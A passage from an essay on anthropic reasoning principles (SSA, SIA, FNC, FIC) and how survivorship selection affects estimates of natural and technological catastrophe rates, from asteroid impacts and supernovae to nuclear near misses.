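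Asteroids illustrate the practical difference. If one particular asteroid were on course to hit the Earth, we could infer nothing from it about asteroids in other solar systems, so a follower of SSA has no special reason to expect it. But the process that forms solar systems may leave most of them with more asteroids than we think, which would shorten the lives of civilisations everywhere. Knobe and colleagues therefore advise worrying more about a large number of undetected asteroids than about the orbit of each known one. Likewise, they would worry less about one nearby star exploding than about supernovae being deadlier to life than scientists believe.

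Most hazards are partly common to many planetary systems and partly local. According to models of its dust disc, the nearby star Tau Ceti may have 1.2 Earth masses of colliding bodies up to 10 kilometres in size, compared with about 0.1 in the Solar System's outer belt. Ćirković suggests that any rocky planet there is bombarded much more heavily than the Earth has been. To the extent that the number of asteroids varies from star to star for local reasons, the Earth's impact record is evidence about a local rate, and SSA gives no reason to correct it. A correction could apply only to the part of the rate that is both unknown and common to many systems.

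SIA also removes the universal argument, because a universe of long-lived civilisations contains more people one could be. Knobe and colleagues accept this, but set SIA aside because they consider it controversial.

### The claim that SIA does not escape

Simpson disagrees with them about SIA. He replaces civilisations with urns and people with balls, each numbered by its place in its urn. Someone pours all the urns together and draws one ball. In one example, 20 balls are spread over ten urns in one of three ways. Drawing a 3 rules out one arrangement and favours a second over the third by 5 to 1, because the second has five times as many 3s. In general, drawing a low number favours smaller urns.

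He then argues that a preference for a larger total number of balls makes no difference. A large total could come from a few enormous urns or from many small ones, and the many small ones would contain far more low numbers. So we should expect civilisations to be small under SIA as well.

The arithmetic is correct if the total number of people does not depend on the size of civilisations. Suppose a million people live either in 1,000 civilisations of 1,000 people or in ten civilisations of 100,000. The first arrangement contains 1,000 people with birth rank 500, and the second contains only ten. SSA and SIA both favour the smaller civilisations by 100 to 1.

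But suppose there are 100 civilisations whether they are small or large. Each contains one person with a rank of 500, so there are 100 such people in either case and SIA gives even odds. SSA still favours the smaller civilisations by 100 to 1. Whether the principles agree therefore depends on whether there are fewer civilisations when they are larger. This could happen if expanding civilisations take up the room in which others would have arisen. It usually doesn't happen when a planet avoids an asteroid or a war, since its survival does not prevent life from starting in another galaxy.

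Simpson also objects that the usual SIA calculation can make an observer almost certain, before she considers her birth rank, that her civilisation is near the largest possible size. If each size N up to 10¹⁰⁰ starts with a probability proportional to 1/N, SIA gives a probability of 99 per cent to sizes between 10⁹⁸ and 10¹⁰⁰. This is strange, but learning her birth rank divides the probability of each size by N, which restores the original distribution with only the sizes below her rank removed. The objection applies only to someone who doesn't know her place in history, and nobody who estimates catastrophe rates is in that position.

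The agreement he finds between SSA and SIA, including the estimate of 0.2 per cent a year, therefore depends on an assumption about how a total number of people is divided among civilisations, and does not hold under SIA in general.

### FNC in a very large universe

FNC agrees with SIA only while the universe is small enough that any given set of memories is unlikely to exist anywhere in it. The larger the universe is beyond that size, the less they agree.

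Suppose the 100 planets are part of a much larger set that shares the same risk. Let x be the expected number of survivors with exactly the same memories as a given observer if the risk is high, and 90x the expected number if it is low. The chance that at least one such person exists is about 1 − e⁻ˣ if the risk is high and 1 − e⁻⁹⁰ˣ if it is low. When x is one in ten thousand, the odds for low risk are about 90 to 1. They fall to about 11 to 1 when x is 1/10, 1.6 to 1 when x is 1, and practically even when x is 10.

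This resembles the full shadow but goes further. Someone who takes survival as given can still learn about P from the traces in her record. In a large enough universe, every possible record exists somewhere at any P between 0 and 1, so under FNC the traces are not evidence either. Her estimate stays at the prior, which may be above or below the face-value estimate, so the floor no longer holds. The problem extends beyond catastrophes, since under FNC she could not learn from any experiment in such a universe.

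Neal replies that the universe would need to be extraordinarily large. He generously assumes that the part we can observe has 10²² planets with life, each with ten billion people at a time for ten billion generations, which makes 10⁴² observers. If each of a person's hundred billion neurons stores just one bit, the number of possible sets of memories is about 1 followed by 30 billion zeros. The universe would have to be larger than its observable part by nearly that factor before a second person with the same memories became likely.

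Errors alone don't undermine FNC in a universe smaller than that. On a billion inhabited planets, somebody will probably get a badly misleading result from an experiment. But FNC conditions on all of an observer's memories, and someone with those memories is much more likely to exist if the result she remembers is correct.

Neal allows that the universe may be infinite, but argues that this would also disturb ordinary ideas about decisions and ethics, because every outcome would happen somewhere whatever anyone did. Thought experiments that assume an infinite universe may therefore rely on common-sense premises that would not hold in it. This is a good reason to be cautious about the thought experiments, but it leaves open what a follower of FNC should do if the universe is infinite. Knobe and colleagues think inflation makes the universe infinite, with infinitely many exact copies of every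 person. The follower could restrict FNC to the region she can observe, but the fact that a region is hers is indexical information, which FNC excludes.

### Full indexical conditioning and the narrow class

Brewer and colleagues propose full indexical conditioning (FIC) as a way to keep the detailed evidence that FNC uses without its preference for crowded universes. For an observer called Alice, the likelihood of a hypothesis is

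(chance that someone with Alice's memories exists) × (chance that a random draw from the reference class picks her, if she exists).

The first factor comes from FNC and the second from SSA. Neal had named this approach but rejected it because he thought it required every person to have a unique "essence" beyond her memories. For Brewer and colleagues, the draw means only that a programmer who writes software for reasoning from one's memories cannot predict which of the universe's observers will use it.

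The second factor affects what the principles imply about how common life is. Suppose Alice begins with no idea how often life arises on a suitable planet or how often it leads to observers, so she gives equal weight to each power of ten for both rates. Under FNC, her existence alone makes her 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Under FIC, she can only rule out observers being so rare that there would probably be none.

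For the 100 planets, FIC gives the same results as SSA. If the risk is low, there are 90 times as many survivors as if it is high, but each has 101/190 of the chance of being drawn, so the odds are again 48 to 1. FIC therefore still needs a reference class. Brewer and colleagues claim that any class large enough for the question gives the same substantive conclusions.

The main example is Alice's birth in Wales. Wales's share of the world's population equals its share of the United Kingdom's population multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the world's. If Alice's reference class is the United Kingdom, her birth is evidence that Wales has a large share of the United Kingdom's population. If her reference class is the whole world, her birth is also evidence that the United Kingdom has a large share of the world's population. This second conclusion doesn't change the first, provided that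 she considers the two shares independent.

That condition is a problem for catastrophe rates, because a single rate can determine several shares. In the 100-planet example, using the class of everyone on the planets gives odds of 48 to 1 in favor of low risk. If the class also contains ten trillion observers elsewhere whose number has nothing to do with the crisis, the odds rise to 89 to 1. They rise because the planets hold a larger share of all observers if the risk is low, so living on one of them is also evidence of low risk.

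Counting the people in long futures can shift the odds toward high risk. Suppose each surviving planet has a trillion more people if the risk is low and a billion more if it is high. For an observer among the first billion after her planet's crisis, the odds are 48 to 1 for low risk if her reference class ends with her generation, but about 10 to 1 for high risk if it includes everyone who will ever live on these planets. Both classes include the people whose planets died, so both seem broad enough for a question about the chance of survival. Brewer and colleagues note that links between unknown quantities, such as risk and future population, are normal in their method, but they support their general claim with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work. On this evidence, their claim does not settle which broad class to use.

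They warn that a reference class smaller than the set in question gives wrong results, as Bostrom showed with the bearded men. They do not discuss the anthropic shadow, but their warning counts against the narrow class it needs. The question is what share of planets survive, and a class of only post-crisis observers leaves out everyone on the planets that did not.

Neal's test for anthropic reasoning leads to the same verdict. He imagines companions who share all of an observer's information and should therefore agree with her, such as intelligent beings living in the atmospheres of stars. Suppose such beings live at all 100 stars and no war on a planet can harm them. Those at our star see that the people on Earth have survived, which had a probability of 1 per cent if the risk was high and 90 per cent if it was low. If their class contains only beings like themselves, they favour low risk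 by 90 to 1. But a human whose class contains only post-crisis humans still gives even odds after hearing everything these beings know.

Under SSA, they can be sure of agreeing only if they use the same reference class and it includes both of them. If a billion of these beings live at each star and the class also contains the human survivors, both sides get 48 to 1. The beings here have the same effect on the calculation as the people who lived before the crisis, because their number does not depend on who survived it.

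Someone who accepts either argument can reject the full shadow without giving up SSA, but cannot reject the doomsday argument on the same grounds. A class that includes future people is larger than the question requires, not smaller. Brewer and colleagues keep the factor of 1/N on which the doomsday argument depends, where N is the number of humans who will ever live, but they regard it as modest evidence, which better information about the future could outweigh.

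## Natural catastrophe rates under each principle

How much the choice of principle matters for a real hazard depends on what evidence there is besides our own survival. Two published estimates of natural risk are meant to correct for selection. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the age of our species to set an upper bound on the yearly risk of human extinction. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) uses the date the Earth formed to set an upper bound on the rate of events that would sterilise planets. Thomas argues that neither estimate needed correcting.

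### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Nobody can count past extinctions of *Homo sapiens*, and any list of known hazards may leave some out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid both problems by using the age of the species, which reflects every natural cause of extinction at once. They assume a constant chance μ of extinction per year, so the chance of surviving for t years is

exp(−μt).

This is also the likelihood of μ for someone who knows that the species has lasted t years. The fossils of modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so the first calculation uses a t of 200,000 years.

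They compare each rate with a baseline of one in 100 million a year, at which the species would almost certainly have survived this long. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, the species would have had about one chance in ten of surviving this long, and at 1 in 14,000, about one in a million. They conclude that the yearly risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. If the risk has varied, the same limits apply to its average over the period.

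As Thomas notes, these figures compare likelihoods and leave out the prior. Someone who initially thought that a risk of 1 in 14,000 was a million times as probable as the baseline would end up considering the two about equally probable.

A longer record gives a tighter limit. Fossils from Morocco, which are about 315,000 years old but have some primitive skull features, lower the ten-to-one limit to 1 in 137,000. The two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lower it to 1 in 870,000. But every other species in the genus has died out in that time, so this figure is better evidence of how often a whole lineage ends than of how often a single species does.

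All these limits apply only to hazards that have stayed constant or declined. Modern travel could spread a natural disease much further than before, and a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Still, anyone who claims that natural disease now has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also claim that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

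### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues were concerned that our survival might be weaker evidence of a low extinction rate than it looks. If a species needs a very long time to develop language, writing and science, any members able to study its past will find a long history, whatever the extinction rate. The researchers therefore calculated how probable our survival record is, given that the species lasted long enough to produce observers, under four models of how long observers take to appear.

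In the simplest model, observers appear through a single chance event that is equally likely every year. Even if this event is extremely improbable, the correction is small. The ten-to-one limit rises from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 52,000, and the million-to-one limit rises from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. The correction is small because a high extinction rate also limits how long observers can take to appear. If species typically died out after a thousand years, the few that produced observers would have done so unusually early, and their records would typically be about a thousand years long. A record of 200,000 years is therefore still strong evidence against such a rate.

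One further model lets the chance of observers appearing rise over time, and a second requires several steps in sequence before they appear. Both behave in much the same way unless the rise is very steep or the steps are numerous. The second model needs about 16 steps for observers to expect a record as long as ours at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000. With that many steps, observers have less than one chance in a trillion of appearing within 10,000 years.

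The worst case is a model in which observers always take a fixed time τ to appear. The adjusted likelihood is exp(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 190,000 years, the ten-to-one limit rises to about 1 in 4,300. If τ is the full 200,000 years, the likelihood is 1 for every μ, so the record sets no limit on μ.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible because it allows no chance variation in when observers appear. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a species has about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years (the paper gives 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who can believe in that much luck should also allow some chance that observers appeared unusually early. They add that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but this behaviour became widespread in Europe and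 western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some communities were more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing was probably not fixed.

Thomas's reply does not depend on how long observers take. He points out that the adjusted likelihood treats the appearance of observers as given, although a species is more likely to last long enough to produce them if its extinction rate is low. We also know that observers appeared within the 200,000 years. With all of this included, the likelihood is

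(chance that observers appear within 200,000 years, if the species survives) × exp(−μt).

The first factor does not depend on μ, so the original limits are unchanged under all four models, including the fixed-time one.

In the fixed-time case, suppose that every species needs exactly 200,000 years to produce observers, and that a trillion species have a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 while another trillion have a risk of 1 in a million. About 2,000 species in the first group would survive that long, compared with about 819 billion in the second. All the surviving species would find the same record of survival, but nearly all of them would belong to the safer group.

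A follower of SSA can object that this calculation does not divide by the size of the reference class. If many species share the same unknown μ and their populations stay constant, the size of a class containing everyone who ever lives in them is proportional to 1/μ, as with the planets earlier. Dividing by this size makes the likelihood proportional to μ × exp(−μt), which is highest at μ = 1 in 200,000. The limits below come from comparing each rate with the one the evidence supports best.

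| Principle | Ten-to-one limit on yearly risk | Million-to-one limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditioning on this species, SIA, FNC | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| SSA, everyone in all such species | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| SSA, only people whose species is the same age as ours | None | None |

With the broad reference class, the limits on catastrophe rates change by at most about a factor of two, which is small for a risk this uncertain. The limits disappear only with the narrow class, or under ordinary conditioning if the evidence is only that some species somewhere has survived. The doomsday argument can also weaken the limits under SSA if safe species go on to have enormous populations.

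### The Earth's late formation

Tegmark and Bostrom were interested in events that would destroy a planet or everything around it. In one scenario, a particle collision creates a black hole that swallows the Earth. In another, it creates a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. The most extreme is vacuum decay, the phase transition mentioned earlier, which would spread as a bubble at the speed of light. Tegmark and Bostrom did not want to count life's long survival on Earth as evidence against such events.

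Other planets provide the evidence about black holes and strangelets. If any of the seven planets besides the Earth had collapsed, its mass would still pull on the others, but astronomers would notice that the planet was gone. These seven planets have therefore each lasted 4.6 billion years, or about 32 billion planet-years together. If each faces the same independent risk, the average time before a given planet collapses is more than about 10 billion years, at 95 per cent confidence. Selection could still affect this evidence if the collapse of one planet would have released particles that then destroyed the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom reduce that concern by pointing to intact planets around other stars and to the many stars more than 10 billion years old, which would capture such particles more easily than a planet would.

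None of this evidence helps with vacuum decay, because a vacuum decay bubble travels at the speed of light and nobody can see it destroy something else before it arrives. The argument for this case uses the Earth's date of formation instead. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached their region. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late compared with many habitable planets.

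The calculation starts with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time. If the average interval between sterilising events is τ, the chance that a region survives until time t is exp(−t/τ). Tegmark and Bostrom multiply the number of planets formed at each time by this chance and find what share of observers would live on planets that formed when the Earth did or later. They do not need to know how long observers take to evolve, because the chance of surviving from a planet's formation until observers evolve is the same for early and late planets and therefore cancels.

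If τ were below 2.5 billion years, fewer than one observer in twenty would live on a planet that formed as late as ours, so 2.5 billion years is the lower limit on τ at 95 per cent confidence. The limit is 1.6 billion years at 99 per cent confidence and 1.1 billion at 99.9 per cent. Tegmark and Bostrom think that uncertainty about planet formation could change the result by about 20 per cent. The physicist Jordi Miralda-Escudé pointed out that if bubbles form at a constant rate in each volume of space, the risk to any given place grows with time, which would make the limit stricter.

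Thomas again adds the evidence that this method leaves out. A bubble that reached our region at any time since the Big Bang would have destroyed the Earth or prevented it from forming, so none has reached us in about 13.7 billion years. The chance of this is exp(−13.7/τ), with τ in billions of years, and it falls below 5 per cent if τ is less than about 4.5 billion years. The minimum τ is about 3 billion years at 99 per cent confidence and 2 billion at 99.9 per cent. Including this evidence lengthens the minimum interval by a factor of slightly less than two.

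The weaker limit does not hold under every version of SSA. Tegmark and Bostrom in effect treat us as a random draw from all observers, whenever they live. If the reference class contains only observers who live 13.7 billion years after the Big Bang, all of them are in regions that have survived that long, whether their planets formed early or late, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about vacuum decay. The argument was designed to avoid relying on our survival, but it still needs a reference class that includes observers who lived earlier.

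If one accepts a broader class, the result also gives an upper limit on the risk from particle accelerators. According to an earlier safety report, nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do. Combining this with an average interval of at least a billion years between natural catastrophes, Tegmark and Bostrom put the added risk below one in a trillion a year.

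### Asteroids and the Moon

Ćirković argued in 2007 that the Earth's own past cannot show how common catastrophes are in general, and that we need evidence from astronomy. For asteroids, that evidence is now very good. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a model of the asteroids and comets that pass near the Earth, estimates that 830 ± 60 of them are more than a kilometre across. Telescopes miss some objects, and a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. The model corrects for both, using infrared measurements to find out how much light asteroids reflect.

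Each kilometre-sized object in this population has about a two in a thousand chance of hitting the Earth in a million years. There are about 830 of them, so the model gives an average of one impact every 570,000 to 660,000 years. Objects more than five kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 33 million years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used an older estimate for this size of once every six million years, which is more than five times as frequent.

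Selection has very little effect on these counts. A large impact would have removed only one object from the population, so astronomers would have counted almost the same number if Earth had been hit more or less often. The risk over the next few thousand years depends on the asteroids that are there now, even if there are fewer of them than the average over the past billion years and observers are more likely to appear at such times.

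Lunar craters can be used to check the longer history, because an impact on the Moon does not threaten anyone on Earth. *NEOMOD 3* assumes that the Moon receives one impact for every twenty on Earth and that a one-kilometre asteroid leaves a crater about 20 kilometres wide. The number of craters it predicts lies roughly between two standard estimates from lunar crater counts. The check is weakest for the most dangerous objects, since at these rates only one or two asteroids larger than five kilometres would hit the Moon in a billion years, and most of its large craters are much older than that.

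Telescope counts also limit how much the estimated rate of asteroid impacts can differ between the principles. Dividing by the size of the reference class can only shift probability between rates that are still credible. If kilometre-sized impacts come every 570,000 to 660,000 years, the size of the broad class with constant populations varies by only about 16 per cent across that range. A follower of SSA who accepts the doomsday argument would then have to expect something other than asteroids to end humanity. The exception to this limit is FNC in a universe large enough to contain duplicates of us, because telescope observations are then no more informative than survival.

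### Exploding stars

A supernova within about 65 light years could destroy the ozone layer and cause a mass extinction. *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025) estimates that one occurs this close every 400 to 500 million years, based on a count of nearly 25,000 hot, massive stars within about 3,300 light years, many of which will end as supernovae. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had used a figure of one every 100 million years.

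Almost all of these stars are too far away to have harmed us, so our survival has had hardly any effect on how many we can count. It has no effect on how many supernovae we see in other galaxies, and an estimate based on those gave about 1.4 supernovae per century for the whole Milky Way, whereas the census gives 0.4 to 0.5. If the census is too low by the same factor near the Sun, a dangerous supernova happens about once every 150 million years. The census also leaves out supernovae from white dwarfs, because it covers only the collapse of massive stars.

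With an outside rate, we can test directly for an anthropic shadow. If selection had hidden nearby supernovae from us, the outside rate should be much higher than the rate in the Earth's own record. At the census rate, we would expect about one dangerous supernova in the past 500 million years. Two mass extinctions in that time, the late Ordovician and the late Devonian, may be linked to ozone loss, and the census rate is consistent with a supernova having caused one or both. The Earth's record is a small sample, but it shows no sign of missing events.

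Astronomers can assess the near-future risk from supernovae by looking at individual stars. Quintana, Maltsev and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Milky Way with a Gaia DR3 census of OB-type stars*, extended the search to about 6,500 light years and found 105,971 hot stars. Six of those within about 400 light years may eventually explode, but their analysis suggests none will do so in the next five million years. The nearest of the six is the main star of Spica, about 250 light years away. The dates are rough, and the survey leaves out cool supergiants. Betelgeuse, the best known of these, could explode much sooner, but it is about 720 light years away, too far to be a serious threat.

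Gamma-ray bursts are rarer but can be dangerous from much further away, because they concentrate their energy into narrow jets. Astronomers see them mostly in distant galaxies, where they can't affect whether anyone on Earth survives. *Gamma Ray Bursts Effects on Extinction and Survivability in the Galaxy* (2026) starts from an earlier estimate that the Earth had about a 50 per cent chance of a lethal burst in the past 500 million years, which it converts to an average of 0.88 bursts, or about one every 570 million years. It then places the Earth in a low-risk zone of the galaxy and concludes that our planet no longer looks exceptionally lucky.

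*Is Gamma-ray Burst 221009A Really a Once-in-10,000 Year Event?* (2024) reaches a similar figure by a different method, using the brightest burst on record, detected in October 2022. It considers a model in which such bursts have very narrow jets, so most of them miss us. If that model is right, every place in the galaxy is exposed to a burst strong enough to cause a mass extinction about once every 500 million years. The remaining uncertainty is about how wide the jets are and how much radiation life can withstand, and neither depends on the choice of anthropic principle.

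### Extinction rates of other species

Most species die out for more ordinary reasons than asteroids or exploding stars, such as competition or a changing climate, and the fossil record includes many such extinctions. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a background rate of two extinctions per century for every 10,000 species, or a yearly risk of 1 in 500,000 per species. The estimates for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected range from nearly that high down to about 1 in 40 million. Human relatives seem to have done no better than a typical mammal. After a correction for gaps in the fossil record, the median hominin species lasted about 970,000 years.

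All of these rates are well below the limit of 1 in 87,000 set by our own survival. They are also mostly unaffected by selection, because the extinction of a species of deer or bat rarely affected whether humans would appear. Humans might be safer than the average species, since we are numerous, live in many habitats and eat almost anything. Some hominins are a less reliable guide to natural risk, because our ancestors may have driven them to extinction.

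Selection effects remain for disasters that kill nearly everything at once, such as mass extinctions. The fossil record of the past 541 million years contains five major ones and 13 smaller ones, an average of one every 30 million years, and our ancestors survived all 18. The extinction rates of other species therefore put a good limit on the risk from ordinary causes of extinction, but for the largest catastrophes we need evidence about the hazard itself.

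### Supervolcanoes

Large eruptions are the hardest case because no equivalent of a telescope survey exists for them. Geologists can estimate how often they happen only from deposits on Earth, and only survivors can study those deposits. The estimates also disagree. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite one study that estimates one eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres every 1.1 million years, and a newer one that estimates one every 17,000 years. These differ by a factor of about 65, much more than the 5.5-fold correction in the original shadow argument.

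Evidence about how deadly such eruptions are can replace the missing outside record. If observers nearly always survive an eruption, the correction for selection almost disappears. Toba, the most severe eruption of the past two million years, is a good test. If it nearly killed our ancestors and they survived only by luck, other species should show signs of the same disaster, since our existence did not depend on most of them surviving.

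The evidence suggests that Toba was survivable. Genetic studies show no population collapse around the time of the eruption in most great apes. The possible exceptions are eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans, which lived on the island where Toba erupted. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, and sediments from Lake Malawi show no sign of a severe volcanic winter in East Africa. Those sediments average the climate over decades, so they might not show a short, sharp cold spell. But if people had a 90 per cent chance of surviving such an eruption, the survival-conditioned rate would be only 11 per cent higher than the recorded one.

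This argument does not extend to flood basalts, much larger outpourings of lava that happen about once every 20 to 30 million years. Geologists have linked several of them to mass extinctions, so our ancestors' chance of surviving each one may have been well below 1. We have no outside count to compare with the record, and the fate of other species is less reassuring. The choice of principle could therefore matter more for flood basalts than for any other natural hazard considered here.

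### The hazards compared

These rates count events, most of which would probably leave some people alive. *Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across all the environments where humans live and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. Even if every flood basalt, dangerous burst or supernova, and impact by an asteroid more than five kilometres across wiped out humanity, the total yearly risk would be about 1 in 13 million at the rates given above.

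The table gives the average interval between events. The face-value column uses the record of the Earth or of our region of space. The survival-conditioned column assumes that observers survive one event in ten, as in the example from Ćirković and colleagues, except for human extinction and vacuum decay, which nobody survives. For impacts and exploding stars, the face-value figures count only mass extinctions that such an event caused or may have caused, so they are very rough. The last column does not cover FNC in a universe with duplicates. Where there is no outside evidence, it is based on the result that the true risk is at least the face-value risk.

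| Hazard | Face-value interval | Survival-conditioned interval | Outside evidence | What holds on every principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from all natural causes | At least 87,000 years (ten to one) | No limit in the worst case | About 500,000 years for a typical vertebrate species | About 500,000 years or more if humans are typical, leaving out disasters that kill nearly everything |
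| Asteroids over 5 km | About 500 million years for an impact that causes a mass extinction | About 50 million years | 33 million years, from telescope surveys | About 33 million years, with many of the impacts survivable |
| Supernovae within 65 light years | 250 million years or more | 25 million years or more | 400 to 500 million years, or about 150 million if the star census is too low | At least about 150 million years |
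| Lethal gamma-ray bursts | About 500 million years or more | About 50 million years or more | 500 to 570 million years | About 500 million years, if the models of the jets are right |
| Vacuum decay | At least 4.5 billion years (95 per cent) | No limit from survival alone | At least 2.5 billion years, from the Earth's formation date | At least 2.5 billion years, unless SSA's class contains only observers living at the same time after the Big Bang |
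| Eruptions over 1,000 cubic km | 17,000 years to 1.1 million years | 1,700 to 110,000 years | None for frequency; most apes show no collapse after Toba | Close to the face-value interval, because most such eruptions are probably survivable |
| Flood basalts | 20 to 30 million years | 2 to 3 million years | None | No longer than 20 to 30 million years, with no agreed minimum |

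## Nuclear war, other technological catastrophes and AI

For natural hazards, the best evidence usually comes from places where nobody's survival was at stake, such as the Moon or other galaxies. We have no such evidence for technology, because nobody has watched another civilisation build nuclear weapons or AI. All the evidence comes from one planet whose inhabitants are still alive. However, the record is short, so the anthropic principles' conclusions can differ much less than they could over 200,000 years of human survival.

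### Disasters, near misses and survival

The history of dangerous technology includes disasters that killed some people, near misses that could have been far worse, and humanity's survival so far. Selection affects these kinds of evidence to very different degrees.

Survivorship bias hardly affects rate estimates for disasters that leave nearly everyone alive. If an event has one chance in a thousand of killing all observers, conditioning on survival raises the estimate of its rate by only about 0.1 per cent. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), which analyses deaths in armed conflicts, treats the bias as negligible before 1960, because until then a war was very unlikely to affect all of humanity. A bigger problem is that the worst wars are rare, so the samples are small. This problem would be just as serious if no war could ever kill everyone. Raw death tolls seem to show that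 wars are becoming more violent, while tolls adjusted for world population seem to show the opposite. The book calls both readings naive because they ignore how much depends on extreme events.

Near misses involve two unknowns: how often they happen and how likely each one is to escalate. The fact that none escalated is evidence that escalation is unlikely. Selection weakens this evidence only to the extent that escalation would have left nobody to study it.

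Extinction leaves no one to record it, so the only evidence is that it hasn't happened. In the table, many planets share the same unknown risk. If there is only one planet, or each planet's risk is independent, the first column applies throughout.

| Record | Ordinary conditioning on this planet, SIA, FNC | SSA, everyone up to now | SSA, only people living now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters that nearly everyone survives | Face-value rate | Almost the same | Almost the same |
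| Near misses that did not escalate | Evidence that escalation is unlikely | Somewhat weaker evidence | No evidence if escalation always kills everyone, otherwise weaker evidence |
| No extinction so far | Evidence that the risk was low | Weaker evidence | No evidence |

### A limit on the disagreement

The full anthropic shadow comes from dividing the likelihood of the record by the chance of surviving long enough to have it. When someone compares two rates, taking survival as given therefore multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

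(chance of survival at the lower rate) / (chance of survival at the higher rate).

The rest of the record counts equally in both calculations. If the reference class also includes people who lived earlier, the effect is smaller, because the number of earlier people depends less on the rate.

Suppose a new technology has existed for five years, and its yearly risk of killing everyone is either 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The chance of surviving five years is 90.4 per cent at the higher rate and 99.5 per cent at the lower, a ratio of 1.10. Someone who starts out thinking the two rates equally likely raises the probability of the lower rate to 52 per cent if they count survival as evidence, and leaves it at 50 per cent if they take survival as given.

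Over 200,000 years, the same formula allows disagreement by a factor of about 1.2 million for yearly risks of 7 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 million.

The ratio cannot exceed one divided by the chance of survival at the higher rate. If humanity had an 80 per cent chance of getting this far under the more dangerous hypothesis, the choice of principle changes the odds by a factor of at most 1.25. For the factor to reach ten, that chance must have been 10 per cent or less. The shadow therefore matters little for a new technology unless its past risk was very high.

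*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* examines a safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider based on the survival of the Moon. If the collider were almost certain to produce a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should already have produced at least ten thousand of them on the Moon, and the Moon would have had practically no chance of surviving. But a safety case also has to exclude much smaller risks. On the most conservative calculation, if the collider had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the Moon would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Even if nobody could have lived on Earth after the Moon was lost, treating its survival as given would change the odds between that risk and no risk by a factor of only 2.7.

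This limit does not apply to doomsday arguments such as Simpson's, which depend on how many people are still to come rather than on how long a particular technology has existed. It also does not apply to the Great Filter argument, which starts from the absence of any sign of alien civilizations rather than from a record of survival, or to FNC in a universe with duplicates of us, where the rest of the record also stops being evidence.

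### Nuclear near misses since 1945

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but there have been close calls. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 between 1962 and 2002. In 1979, the North American air defence command mistook a tape of a training exercise for a real attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alert there. In 1995, Russia misidentified a research rocket. Other cases came from escalating conflicts, including two between India and Pakistan.

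Four of the 13 cases date from October and November 1962, during or soon after the Cuban missile crisis. In that crisis, a Soviet submarine captain ordered the use of a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, refused to allow it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times prevented disaster by disobeying protocol.

The length of such a list depends on what counts as a near miss. Lewis and colleagues leave out weapons accidents and the Berlin crisis of 1961, and they warn that the lack of known cases in China and North Korea may only reflect secrecy. Bennett counts 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered doing so, and 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might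 have led to nuclear war. The US military has long put the number of its serious nuclear weapons accidents at no more than 32, but the journalist Eric Schlosser says that its list has errors and omits important events (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Interview with Eric Schlosser*, 2023).

A longer list of near misses does not by itself imply a higher risk of war. Suppose every incident on a list had the same unknown chance of escalating. If that chance were above 21 per cent, the probability that 13 incidents would all end peacefully would be less than one in twenty. For 60 incidents, the limit falls to 5 per cent. The longer list gives a lower limit per incident but contains more incidents, so the two effects nearly cancel. Over the 81 years since 1945, the shorter list gives an upper limit of about 3.3 per cent a year and the longer one about 3.6 per cent. Ignoring the near misses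 and using only the 81 years without nuclear war also gives 3.6 per cent.

Near misses therefore improve the estimate only if we have separate evidence of how close each one came to war. Spencer Graves suggests choosing a list of incidents, modelling the time between them, and assigning a subjective probability that each would lead to war if it happened again. A critic called the last step mere speculation. Graves replied that refusing to speculate has the same practical effect as calling the probability negligible, which he considers unrealistic.

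He is right that leaving out the number doesn't avoid the judgement, but the record puts some limits on the guesses. If each of the 13 incidents had a 10 per cent chance of escalating, there was a 25 per cent chance that none would. If each had a 30 per cent chance, the chance that none would escalate falls to 1 per cent. The absence of war therefore favours the 10 per cent figure by 26 to 1.

This ratio depends on the anthropic principle only if a nuclear war could have killed the observers. The earlier Cold War calculation assumed that a nuclear war would kill everyone, but a real one would probably leave many survivors. If one war in ten would have killed everyone, taking survival as given reduces the ratio from 26 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The ratio falls to 1 to 1 only if every war would have killed everyone.

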